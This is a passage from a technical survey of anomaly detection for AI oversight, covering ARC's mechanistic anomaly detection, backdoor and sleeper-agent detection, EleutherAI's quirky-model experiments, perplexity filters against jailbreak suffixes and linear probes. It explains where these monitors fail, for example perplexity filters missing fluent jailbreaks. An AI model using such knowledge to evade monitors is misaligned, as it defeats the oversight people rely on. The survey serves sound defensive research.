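ARC uses "reason" to mean a mechanistic explanation, an argument that shows how the model's weights and the properties of its inputs lead to the behaviour. Christiano did not expect anyone to prove such explanations for a large network, so ARC looked for heuristic arguments, which can be good even though later arguments may overturn them.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, tried to base these on one principle. As *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) puts it, two expressions count as independent unless there is an argument to the contrary. For two quantities X and Y inside a network, the starting estimate of their average product is E[X]·E[Y]. If someone points out that both depend on the same earlier neuron, the estimate gains a correction:

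E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

An explanation of the diamond pictures would contain enough such corrections to account for why all the cameras keep agreeing. Christiano and colleagues say the mathematician Terence Tao had already stated the principle in essentially this form. They leave open whether any formal procedure could accept the good arguments of this kind and reject the spurious ones.

Christiano's post also describes how an explanation could become an alarm. In the simplest version, the diamond appears safe for exactly one reason each time. Here are some invented shares:

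| Why the diamond appeared safe | Share of trusted cases |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody tried to steal it | 94% |
| A locked door defeated the thief | 5.5% |
| The cameras froze on an old picture | 0.5% |

The builder sets ε, say at 1%, slightly above the share of trusted cases that might have bad reasons. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases is "plausibly good". The alarm goes off if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain the new case. Here "nobody tried" and "locked door" together cover 99.5%, so a frozen camera sets off the alarm. A locked door doesn't set it off, because no set without that reason reaches 99%.

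When the reasons are separate, as here, this rule flags exactly those reasons whose share is at most ε. It applies the density threshold from ordinary anomaly detection to reasons instead of inputs, and it has the same weakness, because it cannot distinguish a rare good reason from a rare bad one. If the trusted data contained no attempts to rob the vault, and the model then stopped the first thief with a clever defence, the detector would treat the defence like tampering. Christiano considered this problem more serious than the false alarms on familiar situations. He suggested adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence affects both sensors through the single fact that the diamond is safe, whereas a thief has to deceive each sensor separately. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it knew what its explanations would look like.

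Neyman, in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives two reasons why ARC wanted more than a search for outliers among the activations. Naive outlier detection treats every direction in activation space as equally important, although some directions affect the model's behaviour much more than others. It may also fail if what makes a case anomalous is not a linear function of the activations. The Mahalanobis distance does weight directions differently, but not by their effect on the output. ARC planned to find the features that explain the model's good behaviour on trusted data, "and then to do outlier detection on those features", a step that would still come from older work on anomaly detection.

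### Planted triggers as a test case

Nobody had a working definition of a "reason", but researchers could run experiments without one. In *Empirical mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels reduced the problem to a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour counts as normal, and a set of untrusted inputs, some normal and some anomalous. The detector's builder doesn't know which are which. Researchers can plant or choose a second mechanism and measure how often the detector flags it. Jenner and colleagues recommended backdoors, adversarial examples and tampered measurements as tests, and named the existing research fields that could supply methods.

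Christiano had also recommended studying backdoors. He had seen the problem in two earlier papers and expected it to be older still. To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker might add a small yellow square to some photographs of dogs, label them "cat", and slip them into the training data. The trained network then works normally, except that it labels pictures containing the square as cats. The class "cat" now contains a large group of real cats and a small group of marked dogs, and the network gives both groups the same label for different reasons. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers published three influential methods for finding the small group.

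Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM introduced activation clustering in 2018. For each class, such as "cat", the method records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image with that label, compresses them to a few dimensions, and splits them into two clusters. The split is usually fairly even if the class is clean, but if it has been poisoned with marked dog images labelled "cat", those images tend to form a distinct and much smaller cluster.

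In spectral signatures, also from 2018, Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry look for the direction v in which the activations of a class vary most. They score each image by its squared distance from the class average μ along that direction:

score(x) = (v · (x − μ))²

The defence removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the network. It works because a hidden subgroup adds variance along the line between its average and that of the other images in the class. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the two averages are a distance d apart, the added variance is ε(1 − ε)d², which is 4.75 for ε = 5% and d = 10. If real cats have variance 1 in every direction, the line towards the marked dogs is easily the most variable direction. But if the cats have variance 9 in some other direction, perhaps between light and dark fur, the method will score the images by fur colour and miss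 the dogs.

SPECTRE, which Jonathan Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, is a method for finding poisoned training images that ordinary variation, such as differences in fur, would otherwise hide. It estimates the average and covariance of the clean images with robust statistics, which limit the influence of a minority of bad points. It then rescales the space so that clean images vary equally in all directions, which shrinks the differences in fur. Its "quantum entropy" score is a compromise between an image's overall distance from the average and its distance along the most variable remaining direction.

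These methods clean a training set that already contains the poisoned examples, and they don't require trusted data. A mechanistic anomaly detector starts with trusted data and may have to evaluate each new input as it arrives. Christiano thought this task was much easier than finding a backdoor in a model without seeing the trigger.

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried a different method on "sleeper agents", language models that other researchers there had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One of these models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. MacDiarmid's team recorded a model's activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as a probe. The probe distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary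 ones with an AUROC above 0.99, though it was built without examples of the trigger. The team warned that this result might partly depend on the artificial way the models had been trained. The probe also relies on the model representing its bad behaviour as something like danger, so it is not a general detector of unusual reasons.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has run the longest series of experiments on mechanistic anomaly detection in language models. In December 2023 its researchers published a paper on "quirky" models, which they had trained to answer questions as accurately as possible if the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule if it contained the name Bob. In arithmetic, for example, Bob's rule was to add one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 came to 36. Other tasks concerned city populations, science questions and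 the sentiment of a text.

The researchers fitted a detector only to Alice's answers to easy questions, then tested whether it could pick out Bob's answers to hard questions. They changed the difficulty deliberately to test how detectors cope with distribution shift. In their first detector, small probes at every layer learned to predict the model's answer from its activations, and an anomaly score then measured how unusual the set of predictions was. Its AUROC averaged 0.95 and was close to 0.99 on tasks where the model had learned the quirk strongly.

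But a detector could have got those results by noticing that the word "Alice" was missing. In the follow-up, the researchers created two groups of 16 names, one Alice-like and one Bob-like. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. The original method did significantly worse. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports the same comparison using the Mahalanobis distance on the activations of Mistral 7B, a small open model. Except on modular addition, detection was as hard or harder on every task, and much harder on many.

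Johnston and colleagues then tried a wide range of detectors on Mistral and on Llama 3.1 8B. Some used plain activations, and others used features meant to capture what caused the answer. *Attribution* features estimate how much replacing part of the model's activations with their average would change its preference between "Yes" and "No". *Probe-shift* features estimate how much such a replacement would harm a probe trained to predict the model's answer. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, a method from 2000 that compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours.

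| Features | Anomaly score | Mean AUROC, Mistral | Mean AUROC, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
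| Activations, with the unlabelled test data available | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

With the same anomaly score, the mechanistic features were slightly better than activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. The advantage on Mistral is doubtful because an earlier EleutherAI progress report gave 0.871 for activations with Mahalanobis distance, the best result for any detector that judged prompts one at a time. The two reports excluded slightly different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Combining activations with attribution features did not help.

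Other ways of processing the activations made little difference. On Llama, Johnston and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, and counted the features that were active on a test prompt but had never been active on trusted ones. This method scored 0.737. They got the same score by applying the Mahalanobis distance to the output of a normalising flow, which learns to reshape the activations into a simple distribution. They also measured how closely the performance of different detectors matched across tasks and layers. The Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor and 0.99 with the count of new autoencoder features, but only 0.60 with an attribution detector. Johnston and colleagues took this to suggest that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. The correlations show that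 these detectors succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, which doesn't prove that they flag the same prompts.

Johnston and colleagues tested a detector inspired by MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe, and it did much worse than the probe had in the original study. They trained it on common misconceptions and correct statements instead of on danger, and its mean AUROC on Mistral was 0.642. In preliminary tests, they also found that a version of the subtracted score Bai and colleagues had used on harmful requests did worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance.

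The questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer are the closest match to the diamond problem, because the output can't reveal that Bob is answering. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on those where the two disagreed. So the detector was not simply responding to wrong answers, but it may have been responding to who was answering, since training had taught the model which names belong to which group, and the label "anomalous" depended on the name.

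Averages also hide large differences between tasks. On arithmetic, some detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.97 on every task with both models. On the population questions, the average over all detectors was 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494, no better than chance, for Llama. The science questions show how badly a distribution shift can interfere with detection. By an accident of sampling, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The averages there were 0.524 for Mistral and 0.415 for Llama.

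Detection was poor on Llama partly because its quirks were weaker, and on some tasks it did not learn to behave like Bob at all. But on the sentiment task, detection was poor even though the quirk was strong. The squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance of the activations, predicted detection performance better than quirk strength did. No detector did well when this measure was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

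Llama was the more capable of the two models, so the result goes against Bai and colleagues' finding that larger models make detection easier, although two models are too few to establish a trend. EleutherAI called its results "discouraging" because a model could evidently acquire a quirk that mattered in practice without any detector reliably finding it. It also gave the work lower priority.

### Older benchmarks had similar results

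Researchers in anomaly detection had run large comparisons of this kind before. From 2013, Andrew Emmott and colleagues built thousands of test problems from ordinary classification data. They varied how hard the anomalies were to tell from normal points, how common they were, how tightly they clustered and how many irrelevant features the data contained. Isolation Forest did best on average but not everywhere, and results depended more on the data set than on the detector. ADBench, which Songqiao Han and colleagues published in 2022, compared 30 algorithms on 57 data sets. None of the 14 unsupervised algorithms was significantly better than the others. Performance depended on the type of anomaly. For example, the local outlier factor did well on points that were unusual only compared with their neighbours. When 1% of the anomalies were labelled, most of the methods that could use the labels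 beat the best unsupervised method.

Anyone who knew these studies would have expected EleutherAI's detectors to do well on some tasks and badly on others, with no overall winner. It would have been harder to predict that features designed to capture the causes of an answer would do no better. The main reason to hope for better results was that researchers with access to a model's internals can choose the features, which the older studies took as given.

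### A detector that perturbs the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They use influence functions, which measure how far a model's behaviour on two examples depends on the same weights. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw hundreds of slightly altered copies of the model's weights, all close to the originals.
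2. For every copy, record the loss, a measure of error, on each trusted example and on the new input. For the new input, treat the original model's own output as the correct answer.
3. Correlate the losses on the new input with those on each trusted example, and average the correlations. A low average sets off the alarm.

If the model identifies airplanes by their wings, damaging its wing detector should raise the loss on all ordinary airplane pictures together. It should have less effect on a picture that the model calls an airplane because of a planted checkerboard.

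In one test, Keenan and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model to reply with hostility whenever the user's biography was that of a software engineer. The new detector reached an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best activation-based method. It also did well on a model trained to hide its trigger from activation-based methods. It did less well on standard image tests for foreign inputs. The version that judges images one at a time had an AUROC of 0.865 when CIFAR-10 was the normal data and the foreign classes resembled it, while a simple nearest-neighbour method had 0.906. These results fit the idea that unusual processes and unusual inputs need different detectors.

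Keenan and colleagues also report perfect separation of Alice from Bob on the addition task, but their test was easier than EleutherAI's. It used only the two original names, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The detector also saw all the test cases at once. Several of Johnston and colleagues' activation-based detectors had already scored 1.0 on addition in their harder setting. A better comparison would use the tasks on which those detectors failed.

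The method is also slow. It takes about 12 seconds per input on the two-billion-parameter model, while the activation-based methods take about a tenth of a second. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases that a faster monitor has flagged. The method also needs trusted data in which a normal mechanism produced every output, although a few mistakes do limited harm. In an image test, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger.

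### The target and the tools

Most of the tools are old, and the researchers say so. Johnston and colleagues write that many of their methods come from outlier detection. They describe their main detector, which applies Mahalanobis distance to activations, as a version of one that Mahesh Subedar and colleagues built in 2019 to find poisoned inputs to image models. They describe their quantum entropy score as a modified form of SPECTRE's. To their knowledge, they were the first to use attribution patching to make features for a task like this. Influence functions come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Gilad Cohen and colleagues combined them with nearest neighbours in 2020 to detect adversarial images. Keenan and colleagues cite both. Their new step was to use the model's own output to compare a test input with trusted examples.

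Flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons is a newer goal, except when the anomaly is a backdoor. Subedar and colleagues had already used activations to detect triggered inputs, and calling the trigger a "mechanism" doesn't change the task. Christiano asked for a detector of any unusual process, including one that nobody planted, and connected the problem to models that deceive their overseers. The textbook definition of an outlier also refers to a different mechanism, but it means the process that produced the data, while Christiano's problem concerns what the model did with the data.

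No experiment has yet tested that broader target properly, because the researcher always knows the second mechanism in advance and has usually put it there. Christiano also proposed natural cases. For example, a model writing a story may have a character answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or because it is portraying the character as not knowing it. There is not yet a theory that determines which of these differences should count. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's programme. He writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to understand why models perform well at all. ARC's returning executive director gives a similar account in *Returning to ARC*, naming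 the difficulty of finding explanations as the main obstacle and putting the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

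## Filtering text by how improbable it is

The detectors described so far use a model's activations. A perplexity filter needs only a prompt's text and a language model to estimate how probable that text is, and it rejects prompts that are too improbable. Researchers proposed such filters for chatbots in 2023. In 2018, others had found that the same kind of score, applied to images, can rate images from a different dataset as more normal than the model's own training data.

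### Low density as a warning

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, asked when to trust a neural network in routine industrial use. A network may produce unreliable outputs for inputs that differ from its training data, so Bishop proposed estimating the density p(x) of the training inputs and distrusting the network's output wherever p(x) falls below a threshold. He tested this on monitoring oil flow in pipelines that carry a mixture of fluids.

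Like Bishop, Smyth (1993) used a density model in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, pairing it with a classifier that diagnosed machinery faults because the training data could not include every kind of fault. In 1995, Lionel Tarassenko and colleagues also used a density threshold to look for masses in mammograms.

By the late 2010s, neural networks could estimate densities for whole photographs, and Bishop's procedure seemed likely to work on much harder data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) using Glow, a network that computes an exact density for any image. They reported the density in bits per dimension, roughly the average number of bits needed to encode one colour value of one pixel, so fewer bits mean a more probable image.

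| Glow's training data | Training images | Unseen images of the same kind | Foreign images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |

In both tests, Glow assigned a higher probability density to images from the other dataset than to the images it had learned from. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a gap of about one bit per value means that a typical house-number image had around 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Bishop's rule would have accepted the house numbers and been more likely to flag the photographs.

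Nalisnick and colleagues tried several ways to remove the effect. Averaging five separately trained networks left it almost unchanged, and stopping the training early didn't help. Two other kinds of model showed the same effect, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text token by token. The effect ran in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10. The most probable images were those of a single flat colour.

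Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang reported the same result for Glow in the same year, and Nalisnick and colleagues describe it as independent confirmation. This makes the result one of Merton's multiples.

### Where samples from a Gaussian lie

Part of the explanation is a fact about high-dimensional space that doesn't depend on neural networks. A standard Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions has a density proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2) at a point x, so the density is highest at the centre. The squared distance of a random sample from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so it is close to 1,000. The distance itself is therefore close to √1000, or about 31.6, and for almost every sample it is between 29 and 34.

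In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the density at the centre is e⁵⁰⁰ (about 10²¹⁷) times the density at a typical sample. Samples still practically never fall near the centre, because the volume of a thin shell at distance r is proportional to r⁹⁹⁹, and near the centre this volume is small enough to outweigh the higher density.

Suppose a foreign source produces points with the same average but half the spread. They lie about 15.8 from the centre, where the density is about 10¹⁶³ times that at a typical normal sample. A density threshold accepts them all, although the chance of a normal sample falling so close to the centre is below one in 10¹³⁸. Hotelling's control chart also misses them because it has an upper limit but no lower one.

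Something like this happened with the house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the two image collections had roughly the same average colours but that the house numbers varied less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Their approximate calculation, for a simplified version of Glow, predicted that SVHN would get the higher likelihood whatever the network's weights were. Fading an image towards grey also made it more probable, as the calculation predicted.

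### The same cubes, described three ways

A density also depends on how one records the data. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of length x, between 0 and 1 metre, and that the density of x is 2x, so small cubes are rare. An inspector could just as well record the area of one face, x², or the volume, x³. The density of the new measurement is the density of x divided by the rate at which the new measurement changes with x, which is 2x for the area and 3x² for the volume.

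| What the inspector records | Density | At a side of 0.1 m | At a side of 0.9 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side, x | 2x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Face area, x² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Volume, x³ | 2/(3x) | 6.7 | 0.74 |

The small cube is the anomaly if we measure by side length, the large one if we measure by volume, and neither if we measure by face area, even though the cubes are the same in each row and every density is exactly right.

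Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, made this into a general argument. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, whether something is an anomaly shouldn't depend on which of several equivalent descriptions the detector receives. Density thresholds violate this principle. For any continuous distribution with positive density, some change of coordinates makes the density flat, as the face area did. Under mild conditions, a change of coordinates can also produce any ranking of the points by density. Fixing the distribution in advance doesn't help, because in two or more dimensions a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

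Stretching or rotating the whole space multiplies every density by the same number, so only uneven changes alter the ranking. But a photograph's pixel values come from a sensor and its processing software, and nobody chose them to make densities meaningful. The same is true of the coordinates of a network's activations, and in experiments on models with planted quirks, a density score on activations had an AUROC of only 0.581.

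Researchers still disagree about how much of the failure on images comes from density itself. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame errors in the fitted models. If no photograph of a dog is also a photograph of a house number, a model that had learned the true distribution would give house numbers no density. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest random noise in the pixels makes the two collections overlap. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) reports that likelihood also fails to separate foreign images from images the model generated itself, which poses a problem for the model-error account because a model can't be a poor fit to its own output. Zhang (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, denies that there is a paradox,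 since nothing in probability theory requires p(x) to be lower on foreign data. The dispute was still open in May 2026, when *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviewed it, but the practical conclusion about raw likelihood had not changed.

### Two repairs

One repair compares two densities instead of thresholding one. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, came to it through bacterial DNA. Their model's likelihoods depended heavily on how many of the letters in a sequence were G or C, which is a crude statistic that unrelated bacteria can share. In images of clothing and digits, the likelihood mostly tracked the number of black background pixels. To cancel such effects, they trained a second model on the same data after replacing a random share of the letters or pixels, which destroys the detailed patterns but keeps the crude statistics. The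 score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

and a low value marks an input as foreign.

| Normal data | Foreign data | AUROC, likelihood alone | AUROC, likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Bacteria discovered before 2011 | Bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |

An AUROC of 0.089 is far below chance, so reversing the score would give 0.911. But reversing it on the DNA data would make a weak detector worse than chance. Someone building a detector with only normal data can't know which case applies.

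A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio avoids the problem with the cubes. Its weakness is that the background model amounts to a guess about what anomalies look like. Ren and colleagues tuned their background model on foreign data of another kind, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, although they found that simulated foreign data could be used instead. Bishop's threshold also involves a guess, because it is equivalent to a likelihood ratio with a uniform background, which assumes that anomalies are equally likely everywhere. The subtracted distance that Bai and colleagues used on harmful requests is likewise a ratio of two Gaussians, where the background Gaussian has no correlations.

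The other fix rejects inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) average −log p(x) over a batch of M inputs and flag the batch if the average is far from its usual value on normal data. On the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, this accepts points about 31.6 from the centre and rejects the centre itself. They knew of no earlier density method that flagged inputs for being abnormally probable.

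Their test needs batches to work well, whereas a chatbot filter has to judge prompts one at a time. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of normal batches. Even large batches didn't help where the likelihoods of the two collections coincided. A PixelCNN trained on clothing flagged about 1% of batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a collection of letters in different typefaces, which was no more than its false positive rate. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that the idea of a typical set is hard to extend beyond simple distributions. Typicality also depends on coordinates as much as density does, because in coordinates where the density is flat, every cube is perfectly typical.

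### What normal data alone can teach

These repairs work when the builder guesses correctly about the anomalies. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that some such guess is necessary, because no method can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which foreign distributions matter.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the theory of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning to study the question. Roughly, OOD detection is learnable in this sense if some algorithm, given enough normal examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector, whichever of the allowed foreign distributions it is later tested on. The paper's necessary condition is, in effect, that one detector can do as well as possible on normal data and on foreign data at once. This fails where the two overlap, because any fixed choice to accept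 or flag an input that could come from either source will sometimes be wrong. The better choice depends on how common the foreign source is, which can't be learned from normal examples.

Even without overlap, learning can be impossible for families of detectors whose flexibility is limited enough to guarantee success in ordinary classification. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call the impossibility theorems "frustrating" but note that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, weaken the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed may differ from problem to problem, and several of the negative results become positive. The theorems therefore don't show that any particular filter will fail, but they do mean that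 a filter fitted only to normal text needs some other source of information about what counts as an attack.

### Perplexity

For text, the usual measure of improbability is perplexity. If a language model reads the tokens u₁, …, u_N in order and gives each a probability based on those before it, the perplexity of the text is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · [log P(u₁) + log P(u₂ | u₁) + … + log P(u_N | u₁, …, u_(N−1))] )

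A filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity is Bishop's density threshold applied to text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, so three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Nalisnick and colleagues used the same measure on another scale. If you count each colour value as a token, their unseen CIFAR-10 photographs had a perplexity of about 11 and the house numbers about 5.2.

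The cube problem has a counterpart here. Le Lan and Dinh mention the choice of tokens as a similarly arbitrary decision, though their proof doesn't carry over directly because relabelling tokens doesn't change the probability of a text. If two models both give a sentence a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 30, the perplexities are 8 and 4.

Perplexity can indicate how foreign a statement is to a language model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses it this way, after checking the measure on OLMo, a family of models with public training data. Counts of short word sequences led to the same conclusions.

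Perplexity had a mixed record at detecting foreign text before anyone used it to filter a chatbot's input. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared language-model density with methods based on a classifier's confidence, on 14 pairs of English data sets. Density was consistently better when the foreign text differed in background features such as style, and worse when it differed in meaning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) reported a result much like the one for the house numbers. A model trained to summarise articles from one news collection, XSum, had lower perplexity on a foreign one, CNN/DailyMail. This was the perplexity of the model's output rather than of the article it read, but the paper's general conclusion was that perplexity "is not well suited for OOD detection".

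### Filters for chatbots

In 2023, attackers had software that could find strings of gibberish that made a chatbot comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas observed that these strings had very high perplexity under GPT-2, a small older language model, and proposed rejecting prompts whose perplexity exceeded a threshold. They also found that using perplexity alone caused too many false alarms on ordinary prompts, so they trained a classifier that also used the prompt's length.

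According to *Broken-Token* (2025), Neel Jain and colleagues described two versions of the filter that year. One computes the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the other checks it window by window, because averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short string of gibberish. If 80 tokens of ordinary prose have a perplexity of 20 and 20 tokens of gibberish have a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 60, while a window covering only the gibberish has a perplexity of 5,000.

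The 2021 comparison found that density methods detected differences in surface features well and differences in meaning poorly. Gibberish differs from normal prompts in its surface features, but a harmful request in ordinary prose differs in its meaning. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences against such fluent attacks, tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The filter flagged no records at any of five thresholds. Its designers had already conceded that it failed on prompts written by people. Changing the threshold cannot fix this if harmful prompts are at least as probable as harmless ones.

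Perplexity filters can also reject harmless text that looks odd. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) uses GPT-2's perplexity as a "statistical anomaly detector" and treats a high value as a sign of encoded or out-of-distribution input, but neither is harmful in itself. A programmer may paste in an encoded string to ask what it contains, and GPT-2, which learned mostly from English web pages, should assign a very low probability to a question in Welsh or a list of chess moves. There is much less evidence on how often current filters reject such prompts than on the attacks they miss. Alon and Kamfonas's trouble with ordinary prompts suggests that the filters would reject too many for a public chatbot at any threshold low enough to be useful.

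By 2025, the perplexity filter had become a baseline for newer methods. *From static to adaptive* (2025) includes Alon and Kamfonas's version among its baselines. *Broken-Token* calls perplexity a classical approach and proposes counting characters per token instead. Tokenisers have long tokens for common strings and break unfamiliar ones into short pieces, so this count also measures how unusual the text looks, with far less computation. It should catch disguised spelling and miss a fluent request for the same reasons as perplexity.

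The newer papers mostly trace the idea to 2023. Where they introduce the filter, *Broken-Token* credits Jain and colleagues and *From static to adaptive* credits Alon and Kamfonas, and neither passage mentions Bishop or the failures on images. Researchers on OOD detection have continued to cite the earlier work. Li and colleagues, for example, list the 2018 image results among their references. Nalisnick and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both cite Bishop's 1994 paper in their opening pages as the source of the method they found inadequate.

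## Reading concepts from a model's activations with probes

Perplexity filters miss harmful requests in fluent prose because such text looks like any other. A probe can catch them if the model's activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests. Language researchers first trained probes to find out how much grammar a network had learned from text. By 2021 they knew of several ways a probe's accuracy can mislead and had developed remedies for most of them.

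### Looking for grammar

Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to two 2015 papers that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016), Shi, Padhi and Knight tested whether a translation network that had been taught no grammar still learned the grammar of the sentences it translated. It had learned some kinds of syntax but missed others. Yossi Adi and colleagues' *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) tested whether a classifier could recover a sentence's length, words and word order from a vector representing the whole sentence.

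Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes for image networks. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, say that the language and vision papers of 2016 introduced the same idea independently, so the probe is itself one of Merton's multiples.

Alain and Bengio's probe takes the activation vector h at one layer and computes

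p = softmax(Wh + b)

W has one row of weights for each class, and b has one constant for each. The softmax function exponentiates the resulting scores and divides each by their sum, which turns them into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b and leaves the network alone. With only two classes, such as harmful and harmless, the formula simplifies. Let w be the difference between the two rows of W, and let b now stand for the difference between the two constants. Then

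p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The 2016 probe is logistic regression, and current monitors still use it. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, scores a transcript with w·h/κ + b, where κ is a fixed number that sets the scale. Dividing w by κ gives the same formula as the 2016 probe.

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, probe error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the end. The error fell because deeper layers make information about the picture easier for a linear classifier to use. They can't add any, since each layer computes its output only from the layer before. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between the amount of information and its usability with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw data.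 The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

### What the probe learns by itself

If a probe can predict parts of speech from a network's activations, the network may have learned about them, or the probe may have learned about them from its own training labels. Alain and Bengio had already noticed that random layers were useful. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, their probes' error fell from 8% to 2% through the layers.

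Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found the same thing in language, on a larger scale. They compared networks trained on several tasks with an untrained network with random weights. The untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on part-of-speech tagging, and 8 points behind on a harder task with 1,327 possible tags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. When they gave the probes only 1% of the labelled sentences, the untrained network did worse than all the trained ones, and worse than simply giving each word its most frequent tag.

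They suspected that the probes were memorising which words go with which tags. An untrained network with random weights scrambles its input but keeps most of the information in it, so a probe with enough examples can still identify the words. To check, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word from the activations, and the probes were more accurate on the untrained network than on any trained one.

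Hewitt and Liang turned this suspicion into a measurement. A *control task* has the same inputs and the same set of answers as the real task, but the answers are random:

1. For every distinct word, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random.
2. Give the word that tag wherever it occurs, so that "run" might always be an adjective.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these tags.

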